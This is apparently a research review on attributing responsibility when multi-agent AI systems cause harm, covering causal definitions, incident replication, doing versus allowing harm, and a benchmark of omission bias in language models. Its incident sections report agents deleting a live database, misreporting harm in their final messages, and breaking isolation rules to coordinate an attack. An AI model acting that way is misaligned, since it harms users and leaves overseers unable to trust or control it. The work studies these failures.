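| Language model reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Replacing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
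| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita, told the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita, not told the correct answers | 0.159 | not reported |

In 300 further accidents that no participant had caused, Audita blamed nobody. The language-model judges blamed somebody every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

These scores are weaker evidence for the definition than they seem, because Du and Chen calculated the "true" responsibilities with the same kind of formula and the same duties that Audita uses. The perfect score on robot accidents therefore shows that the program computes what it should, but not that courts or engineers would agree with the result. On the mathematics problems, Audita without duties did no better than replacing one step at a time, so its advantage came from knowing the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of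 duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

The experiments also never needed the most distinctive part of the modified definition, which is holding some variables fixed. In all the models tested, adding a message could not prevent the harm, and Du and Chen prove that in such models nothing has to be held fixed. Their preemption example is easy because a halt had already stopped the first command before a later command caused the accident. The hospital's two orders are harder because if the investigator removes the agent's order, the pharmacy no longer cancels the doctor's, and the patient is injured anyway. Audita's gate would discard the doctor's order and propose the agent's as the cause with nothing held fixed. The replay would then fail, and the program would have to revise its model before it could report a cause.

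Audita searches every combination of candidate messages, so computing time limits the size of incident it can handle. A query took 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting candidates, 15 seconds with 12, and 62.1 seconds with 14. Du and Chen put the practical limit near 8 for an answer within a second. An investigator can wait longer, but the time roughly doubles with each added candidate, so 20 would take about an hour and 30 about seven weeks. A search that follows the causal graph, like the ISI method of Reyd and his co-authors, might handle more candidates, since Audita's record already shows which messages depended on which.

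All of this evidence comes from simulations. The exact replays required models whose weights the researchers controlled, fixed seeds, and a server that ran one replay at a time. On Who&When, whose logs don't allow replays, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, just below the range of 41% to 51% for language-model judges in the same test.

### Random outputs and agents that adapt

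Many hospitals would use a commercial model that they can't rerun exactly. Du and Chen's method for this situation is to compare the frequency of harm over n replays with the cause and n without it. To keep the chance of a false report below α, the drop in frequency must exceed the chosen margin by at least

2 × √(ln(4/α) / 2n).

With α at 5% and 100 replays of each kind, this is about 0.30, so the method would miss many real but moderate effects. With 1,000 replays of each kind, it falls to about 0.09.

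HANSARD relies on repeated replays throughout. Sardianos and colleagues count an event as a cause if removing it lowers the probability of harm by more than a declared threshold, even at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. They have not built or tested HANSARD, which they describe as "an architecture, not a system". If the supplier of a closed model changes it without notice, they recommend making no causal claim.

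HANSARD also addresses the problem that agents may adapt during a replay. Suppose the hospital has a backup agent that places any order it finds missing, and it would copy the same wrong dose. If the investigator removes the ordering agent's prescription, the backup agent orders the overdose and the injury rate barely changes. HANSARD therefore runs the replay twice, once with the other agents free to react and once with chosen events held as they actually happened. When the backup agent is held inactive, the injury disappears and the original order counts as a cause.

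Sardianos and colleagues report the number of pinned agents instead of a degree of responsibility, because Chockler and Halpern's 2004 formula doesn't count pinned variables. Audita uses a newer formula that does count them, and it would give the ordering agent a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Pinning doesn't help if two agents both place the overdose and either order would be enough. Sardianos and colleagues fear that someone could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single agent makes a difference. To detect it, they propose the measure

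(v(all) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all),

where v is the drop in the probability of harm when the investigator removes those agents and lets the rest react. For the two duplicate orders, v(all) is 1 and each agent's v is 0, so the measure is 1. For a chain of three agents, any of which could have prevented the harm, it is (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 is not proof of bad intent, because engineers also duplicate agents to make a system reliable.

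If HANSARD finds no cause, its report gives the largest number of pinned events that the search covered. This result does not establish that anyone is innocent. Naming a company or person as responsible requires matching records from independent organisations, which may be hard to obtain. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

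### Responsibility in probabilistic models

The model itself can also include randomness. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of two autonomous vehicles approaching a junction in snow. Vehicle 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 when it brakes, and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops.

Suppose neither brakes. The method uses the Shapley value, and assumes that any vehicle outside the group under consideration does its best to prevent the crash:

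| Vehicles that keep to their choice not to brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| vehicle 1 | 0.6 |
| vehicle 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

Vehicle 1 adds 0.48 to the probability if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its responsibility is the average, 0.64. Vehicle 2 adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its responsibility is 0.24. Vehicle 1 has more responsibility because it was more likely to stop if it braked. The two responsibilities add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that neither could have removed.

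These numbers apply to the vehicles' strategies rather than to a particular crash. Suppose instead that vehicle 1 brakes and vehicle 2 doesn't. The crash probability is 0.2, and it would have been 0.12 if vehicle 2 had braked too, so vehicle 2's responsibility is only 0.08. A designer choosing a braking policy needs this figure. After a crash, however, an investigator knows that vehicle 1 skidded. If the two skids are independent, braking would then have stopped vehicle 2 with probability 0.4, which is the figure the investigator needs.

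One can judge particular events by combining such a model with structural equations. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) did this for a general class of models in which several agents act over time, chance affects the results, and each agent sees only part of the situation. In the vehicle example, each skid would become a background variable, which the investigator would update on the evidence before changing vehicle 2's action. The amount of computation is again a problem. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) searches for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of changes and concentrates on the promising ones. It then calculates degrees of responsibility from the causes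 found.

### Rebuilding an incident without its log

Outsiders usually have only a news story or a company's statement. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, developed a system called ROGUE-AI that tests the cause such a report names. It builds two offline copies of the incident, identical except that one lacks the hazard the report blames, and runs current AI agents in both. The effect of the hazard is

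Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it).

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the rebuilt version of the incident, a routine test erases 1,206 live records. In the control version, the same test uses a temporary database. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of 15 control sessions.

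This comparison supports the reported cause, but it concerns agents in general, as a trial concerns patients in general. Dawid and Musio's bounds for individual cases can connect the general result to a particular run. If harm never occurs without the hazard, the hazard made the difference in every harmful run. But fifteen harmless sessions without the hazard are still consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 20%, which reduces the lower bound on the probability that the hazard made the difference from 1 to 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. This figure applies to the original deletion only if the original agent and its situation resembled the rebuilt ones.

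Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of those without it. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, differences between types of cause 18%, and differences between models 2%. Whether an incident recurs therefore depends much more on the environment and task than on which of these five models runs the agent. Older models may differ more, since they repeated 23 incidents that none of the five repeated.

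The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, is generous because it includes harm that appeared only with older or weaker models, or after the researchers revised the replication. In the main runs, 32 of the 108 replications showed a statistically significant effect. Rebuilding an incident also involves guesswork. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records, the two versions agreed for only 6 of them on whether the incident recurred.

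Wang and colleagues also looked for causes within single sessions. They stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step and had the same model choose its next step again, five times with the context unchanged and five times with each edit, such as removing the request for the step or adding a warning about the hazard. An edit counted as a cause only if it at least halved the harm, the confidence intervals didn't overlap, and a neutral note of the same length didn't have the same effect. With five repeats, the intervals separate only if harmful choices fall from five to none, so the test misses weaker causes.

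At least one edit met this standard in 118 sessions, and more than one did in 62. The most common causes were that the agent's task included the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had not seen the hazard (53). In another 42 sessions, the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. The agents' own reports were often misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

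In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began communicating during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues replicated the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. In a version with 100 agents and a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of the 50 without a key posted anyway.

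The replication couldn't include the attack itself, which relied on weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. But it suggests that an investigator should look at the decision to leave a shared service within the agents' reach, because their cooperation may have depended on that single choice. By contrast, if any one of 700 agents could have done the damage alone, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/700.

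## Whether the definitions separate causing harm from allowing it

Most people would say that the agent caused the injury in case one, where it orders the overdose, and allowed the injury in case two, where it lets a doctor's overdose through. A rule for AI systems may need to cover both causing and allowing harm. Isaac Asimov's fictional "zeroth law" forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm. Richens and colleagues ask whether the second prohibition describes causing harm through inaction or only failing to help.

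Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between causing harm and allowing it matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn held that killing needs a much stronger justification than letting die, but that letting someone die without justification can be as bad as killing without justification. An investigator who has to apply a rule that treats causing and allowing harm differently needs a test to distinguish them.

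The comparison below uses five versions of the hospital case, all ending in the same injury:

- Overdose order: the agent orders ten times the intended dose.
- Bystander's silence: a doctor orders the overdose. The agent, which only counts stock, raises no alert.
- Monitor's silence: the same happens, but checking doses is the agent's task.
- Silenced alert: a separate program would have alerted the pharmacist to a doctor's overdose, and the pharmacist would have cancelled it. The agent has switched the alert off beforehand.
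- Removed limit: the agent once set a dose limit on the patient's infusion pump, though nobody had asked it to. A doctor orders the overdose, and the limit holds the dose down until the agent removes it.

All five fit the equation H = R AND A, where A is the agent's conduct and R is the other thing the injury needed. Adding detail helps only a little. Let D be 1 if the doctor orders the overdose, K be 1 if the agent switches the alert off, and L be 1 if the alert sounds:

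- L = D AND NOT K
- H = D AND NOT L

The same two equations describe both cases of silence if K stands for staying silent. They also describe the removed limit if L stands for the limit holding the dose down. This kind of detail can distinguish the overdose order from the other four versions, but not those four from one another.

### Why removing a safeguard is hard to classify

The last two versions involve an action, but the dose that injures the patient comes from somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the difference between acting and not acting as separate from the difference between doing and allowing, and illustrates this with two examples. In Philippa Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by not turning up, which looks like doing something through inaction. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor phones her lawyer to cancel a regular payment and a starving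 child dies, which looks like allowing something through action. Philosophers dispute both examples.

It also seems to matter who supplied the protection. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that others have spread, and a passer-by pulls the net away. The passer-by surely kills the jumper, although the fall was already under way. The benefactor also takes protection away, but she had supplied it herself. By this comparison, the silenced alert resembles the net, and the removed limit resembles the payment.

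McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, instead counts withdrawing aid as killing if the aid was working, complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if it was still in progress and needed further contributions from the person who withdrew it. The pump limit worked without further effort by the agent, so removing it would be killing if the patient died. If the agent had protected the patient by resetting the pump every hour and then stopped, it would have let the patient die. Cancelling the payment is also letting die, because the child needed more money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* lists critiques of this account by Isaacs and by Persson and Savulescu, and an alternative by Woollard.

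### Four tests from the earlier sections

The plain causation test gives the same answer for all five versions. In each, the patient would not have been injured if the agent had behaved differently, so the agent's conduct is a but-for cause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the idea that people who do harm cause it, while people who allow harm only fail to prevent it. It argues that people are often responsible for what they allow, such as the death of houseplants they didn't water, and that most current theories of causation count the failure to water as a cause. Bronner (2018) proposed a narrower sense of "cause" that covers only doing, but nobody has made clear exactly what that sense is. Andreas and Günther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual accounts use to handle preemption goes wrong in some cases where one event stops another from preventing an outcome.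 The silenced alert and the removed limit also involve one event stopping another from preventing an outcome.

The default-utility definition of harm doesn't separate the five versions either. If the default is being uninjured, the agent harms the patient in all five. If the default is low enough that the bystander's silence doesn't count as harm, ordering the overdose doesn't count as harm by the doctor either.

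A default action does separate causing harm from allowing it, but the boundary depends on which action the investigator chooses as the default. If the default is doing nothing, ordering the overdose counts as harming the patient. So do silencing the alert and removing the limit, since both safeguards would have stayed in place if the agent had done nothing. Staying silent never counts as harming anybody under this default, even if raising alerts was the agent's only job.

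If the default is raising an alert, all five versions are harmful. Under that default, a program that counts stock harms every patient whose overdose it fails to report. An investigator can avoid both results by matching the default to the agent's duties, but then the distinction between causing harm and allowing it depends on those duties rather than on the definition.

Adding a normality ordering to the causation test has much the same effect. Suppose hospital policy forbids overdoses and switching off alerts, and pump limits normally stay in place once set. The bystander's silence then isn't a cause of the injury, but the agent's conduct in the other four versions is. Audita's register of duties would separate the two silences in the same way. This division groups the monitor's silence with the overdose order, and it can change with the policy. If the hospital had told the agent to clear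 old pump limits every night, removing one would be normal and no longer a cause of the injury.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to keep moral judgement out of the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. First, including it would be circular, because if killing is worse than letting die by definition, the question of whether it is worse is trivial. Second, some cases of letting die are appalling, such as not feeding one's children, while some killings are acceptable, such as killing in self-defence.

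### A baseline that doesn't depend on duties

The best candidate for a neutral baseline is the course of events without the agent. On this account, a person does harm if the harm would not have occurred had that person never existed. I do harm if I drown a man by pushing his head under water, since he would have lived had I never existed, but not if I fail to save him from drowning, since he would have died anyway.

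In the hospital cases, this baseline requires no view about what the agent owed the patient. Without the agent there would have been no overdose order, so the agent caused that injury. In both cases where the agent stayed silent, the doctor's overdose would have gone through without the agent too, so the agent allowed the injury. The alert would have sounded without the agent, so the agent caused the injury by switching it off. But the pump would never have had a limit without the agent, so the agent allowed the injury by removing it. These last two verdicts agree with the comparison to the net and the cancelled payment.

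Shelly Kagan found a counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The new king refuses and the younger brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and lived, so the account implies that the king caused the death, when he only allowed it. One can repair the account by imagining that the agent was absent on that occasion, rather than that he never existed.

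The revised account misclassifies some cases of preemption. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The victim would have died even without Franz, so the revised account wrongly implies that Franz merely allowed the death.

One remedy, based on the modified causation test, is to hold fixed the fact that Hans didn't torture the victim. The victim then lives in the imagined world without Franz. But the investigator should hold fixed only what others did. If they also hold fixed the fact that somebody once set the pump limit, the imagined world contains the limit without the agent that set it, and removing the limit counts as causing harm instead of allowing it.

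A more serious difficulty arises when the agent is already part of the process. Suppose the hospital installed it to replace a pharmacist who used to check every order. The investigator could imagine its absence in at least three ways:

| What the investigator imagines | What happens to the doctor's overdose | An agent that lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Agent absent that day; orders go through unless it objects | the pharmacy fills it | allows the injury |
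| Agent absent that day; orders wait for its approval | the pharmacy never fills it | causes the injury |
| Agent never installed; the pharmacist still checks orders | the pharmacist probably cancels it | causes the injury |

The first two rows differ only in whether the pharmacy's system is set to treat no answer as approval. A vendor could therefore turn a case of causing harm into one of allowing it by changing that setting, even though the agent would have the same task and make the same mistake.

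The third row depends on what the hospital would have used instead of the agent, a factual question that old staffing plans might answer. The investigator can't decide from facts alone, though, whether to remove the agent for a day or from the hospital's whole history. The king's brother is a reason to remove it only for the day. But the hospital gave up its pharmacist because it had the agent, and removing the agent for only one day leaves that out. An investigator who thinks this should count against the agent is relying on its having taken over the pharmacist's task, which is a claim about its duties.

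The investigator can therefore set a baseline without first deciding what the agent owes, provided they remove the agent only for the occasion in question and report how the software treats a missing answer. The drawback is that the monitor's silence gets the same verdict as the bystander's. That seems acceptable, because the two cases differ only in the agent's duties. The investigator can report that the agent allowed the injury and, separately, that preventing it was the agent's job.

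### Path-specific harm

Counterfactual harm in its basic form misses cases of preemption, such as the agent's order that reaches the pharmacy just before a doctor's identical one. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a path-specific version, in which the investigator chooses a set g of causal links along which the replacement may have an effect:

h_g(a, x, y) = Σ Pr(ā would have led to y* through g | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

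The symbols mean the same as in the basic formula, and only the probability has changed. The calculation has five steps:

1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Draw the links between the variables and choose which ones belong to g.
3. Replace the agent's action with the default action.
4. Recalculate every later variable. A link in g carries the new value of the variable it starts from, and any other link carries the actual value.
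5. Compare the person's utility in the result with their actual utility.

In the case of the two identical orders, the investigator leaves out the link from the agent's order to the pharmacy's decision about the doctor's order. In the resulting counterfactual, the agent orders nothing and the pharmacy still cancels the doctor's order as a duplicate, so the patient is unhurt. The harm from the agent's order therefore equals the patient's whole loss.

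This resembles freezing variables in the modified causation test, except that for path-specific harm the investigator has to choose the links and defend the choice. The causation test requires only that some choice of frozen variables makes the outcome disappear. Richens and his co-authors say that the rival default-utility definition works somewhat like calculating the harm for every possible set of paths and reporting the largest figure.

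They illustrate the problem of choosing paths with two stories that share a causal model. In one, Bob has $2 and a thief called Eve is about to steal both dollars. Alice steals one dollar first, which makes Eve give up. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The table gives Bob's utility on a scale from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

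| | Bob's utility | Harm from Alice's act |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | |
| Alice does nothing, all links included | 0 | 0 |
| Alice does nothing, link to Eve's behaviour left out | 2 | 1 |

The figures are the same in both stories. Richens and his co-authors leave out the link in the first story, so Alice's theft counts as harming Bob, and include it in the second, so her shot doesn't. They justify including it by saying that Alice fired because of the effect on what Eve would do. That is a fact about Alice's intention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists intention among the things that people should not confuse with the difference between doing and allowing.

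Richens and his co-authors accept that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, and they leave the choice of paths to whoever asks the question. Medical researchers make similar choices. In a trial where untreated patients get extra care, a researcher who wants to know the effect of the treatment itself leaves out the link from treatment to extra care. This works well when the purpose is clear, but an investigator deciding whether an agent caused or allowed an injury has no such purpose to guide the choice and would need a rule.

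One candidate comes from their own explanation of the theft. To find how harmful an act is apart from its effect on other agents' behaviour, one leaves out every path that runs through another agent. With doing nothing as the default action, this rule gives strange results in the hospital:

- The overdose order reaches the patient through a nurse, who in fact gave the drug. If the investigator leaves out the link from the order to the nurse, she still gives it, and the order has a harm of 0.
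- The silences have a harm of 0 because they match the default. Even with alerting as the default, the harm would be 0, since an alert protects the patient only if a pharmacist responds to it.
- The silenced alert also has a harm of 0, because the alert would have worked through the pharmacist.
- The removed limit is harmful, because nobody stands between the agent and the pump.

The rule therefore implicates only the agent that withdrew its own protection, not the one that ordered the overdose. An investigator could include the path through the nurse by treating the nurse as someone who merely carries out orders, but would then have to explain why the pharmacist is different. The obvious explanation is that the pharmacist is supposed to exercise judgement, which makes the analysis depend on duties again.

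### Production and dependence

The other way to draw the line without a default is to look at how the injury came about. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that the word "cause" covers two relations. An event depends on another if it would not have occurred without it. An event produces another if it helps to generate it or bring it about. Hall's argument concerns five claims about causation:

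- Transitivity: if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e.
- Locality: a chain of intermediate events, unbroken in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: the causal structure of a process depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, and not on what is going on around it.
- Dependence: if e would not have occurred without c, and they are wholly distinct events, then c is a cause of e.
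- Omissions: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause or an effect.

Hall thinks that all five claims are true but that the first three conflict with the last two, so he concludes that they describe different relations. Transitivity, locality and intrinsicness are true of production, and the other two claims are true of dependence. An omission can be a cause in the sense that an effect depends on it, but it can't produce anything.

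An example from Bennett shows the difference. Heavy rain in April stops a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain there would have been no forest left to burn in June, so the June fire depends on the rain, but the rain did not produce it.

In the hospital, an unbroken chain runs from the agent's overdose order through the pharmacy, the nurse and the drug to the patient's heart, so the order produced the injury. No such chain starts when the agent stays silent. Silencing the alert was an event, but the chain from it ends at a speaker that made no sound, and the drug reached the patient by a separate route that began with the doctor's order. The same goes for removing the limit, which only took away an obstacle. In these four versions the injury depends on the agent's conduct, but the agent didn't produce it.

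This matches how most people would describe cases one and two, and it needs neither duties nor a default. However, it implies that the passer-by who pulled the net away did not produce the jumper's death. The verdict can also depend on hidden details of the mechanism. Suppose a magnetic lock keeps the drug drawer shut, and the agent's order opens the drawer by cutting the current. The order then works by removing an obstacle, so on a strict reading it didn't produce the injury either. Hall was much more confident of the distinction than of his definition of production, which he called speculative and limited to deterministic laws under which causes neither act across a gap in time nor come after their effects.

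Philosophers call it double prevention when one event stops a second from preventing a third, as when the agent stops the alert from preventing the injury. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that this is not causation if the first event stops the second before it has begun preventing anything. He adds that the well-known theoretical arguments against counting double prevention as causation apply only to such cases. The agent switched the alert off before the doctor entered the order, so on Skow's view the agent didn't cause the injury. The pump limit was already holding the dose down, so his argument doesn't rule out removing it as a cause. An investigator could check from the timestamps in a log whether a safeguard was already preventing something when the agent disabled it. But an agent planning an injury would probably disable the alert in advance, and it would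 be odd if doing so made the agent less of a cause.

Systems that change continuously raise a further problem, because an outcome may arrive long after the action responsible for it. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, define the primary cause of such an outcome. Their example is a nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees:

| Second | Event | Core temperature | Rise per second afterwards |
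|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | the cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | somebody measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | somebody repairs the pipe | 1,400 | not needed here |

The core passes 1,000 degrees at second 22. The primary cause is the action that completed the condition driving the temperature at that moment. That condition was a ruptured pipe together with a failed cooling system, and the failure of the cooling system completed it. The radiation measurement came later but changed nothing, and the rupture contributed without being the primary cause.

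Khan and colleagues also give a second definition, based on which actions contributed to the outcome, which they describe as a production approach. They prove it equivalent to the first and check it with a modified but-for test. The test replaces the primary cause with an empty action, then does the same to each new primary cause until none is left. They prove that the outcome then disappears or the sequence of actions becomes impossible, unless a condition that could bring about the outcome held from the start. In the example, the core would then have reached only 685 degrees by the time of the repair.

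Only actions in the recorded sequence can be causes on this definition, so silence is never a cause. But the definition draws the line in a different place from Hall. In the reactor example, the primary cause is the loss of a safeguard, which counts because the modeller wrote it as an event that directly speeds up the heating. Similarly, if the model tracks the drug level in the patient's blood instead of the temperature, removing the pump limit is the primary cause of an overdose. If the agent orders an overdose and a nurse then starts the pump, the order isn't the primary cause, because the nurse's action completes the condition. Khan and his co-authors leave indirect causes such as the order to future work.

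### The verdicts side by side

"Yes" in this table means the agent caused the injury or harmed the patient under the test and setting in the first column. In the path-specific row, the default action is to do nothing.

| Test and setting | Overdose order | Bystander's silence | Monitor's silence | Silenced alert | Removed limit | What draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified causation test | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no line |
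| Default utility: uninjured | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no line |
| Default action: do nothing | yes | no | no | yes | yes | whether the agent acted |
| Default action: raise an alert | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no line |
| Causation with normality | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | duty and routine |
| Events without the agent | yes | no | no | yes | no | whether the agent made things worse overall |
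| Path-specific harm, no paths through others | no | no | no | no | yes | who stands in between |
| Production (Hall) | yes | no | no | no | no | an unbroken chain |
| Primary cause (Khan and colleagues) | no | no | no | no | yes | the action that completed the condition |

Three rows separate the overdose order from the monitor's silence, as ordinary speech does: doing nothing as the default action, the course of events without the agent, and production. They differ only when the agent removes a safeguard. Production gives an unexpected answer for the net, and a default of doing nothing treats the benefactor who cancels her own payment as if she had attacked the child. The course of events without the agent gives the expected answer in both examples, so it is the best of the three for an investigator, as long as it is clear what the agent's absence would mean.

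### Whether language models prefer not to act

Developers also have reason to ask whether AI models themselves favour inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions that swap the results of acting and not acting. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

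Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. A model whose answers depend only on what happens to the deer should therefore answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and his co-authors count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

The researchers started from 680 dilemmas in an existing dataset and had a language model rewrite them, which gave 657 usable pairs. Another model then answered each pair in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the pairs in which at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite.

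They tested thirteen models, seven of which appear here:

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

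Most of the models favoured inaction, but Gemini-2.0-flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o leaned towards acting. In the three model families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49.1% at 8 billion parameters to 11.0% at 70 billion.

These rates apply to unusually contentious dilemmas. Average omission bias across the eight models in the main test was about 30% on the 218 selected pairs, 17% on a random sample of all the pairs, and 12% on a sample of the pairs the researchers rejected.

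The wording of the instructions made a large difference. These are averages for the same eight models:

| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% |

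Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model has to give a tentative answer first, it tends to choose inaction and then rationalise it. Thinking step by step halved omission bias but more than doubled action bias, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another. The averages also hide exceptions, such as the smaller Llama model, whose omission bias rose from 49.1% to 89.6% when it stated a principle first.

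A model that leans towards inaction is a poor choice for monitoring, where the usual failure is staying silent. A harm penalty that treats doing nothing as the default action would not correct this tendency and might strengthen it.

OMIT measures which option a model recommends when it has to answer yes or no. It doesn't test whether the model would call either option harmful, and it can't show which definition of harm is right. Using the word "bias" also assumes that only the outcome should matter. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it might have a principled reason to answer "no" both times. Lee and his co-authors say their measure doesn't imply that acting or not acting is morally better.

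Some of the pairs also change more than what happens by default. In one, a person owes an old debt to a relative. The person hasn't started to repay it in the first version, but in the second has already scheduled a bank transfer and must decide whether to cancel it. OMIT classifies leaving the transfer alone as inaction. But if the comparison is with what would have happened without the agent, the repayment is something the person does, because there would have been no transfer without them.
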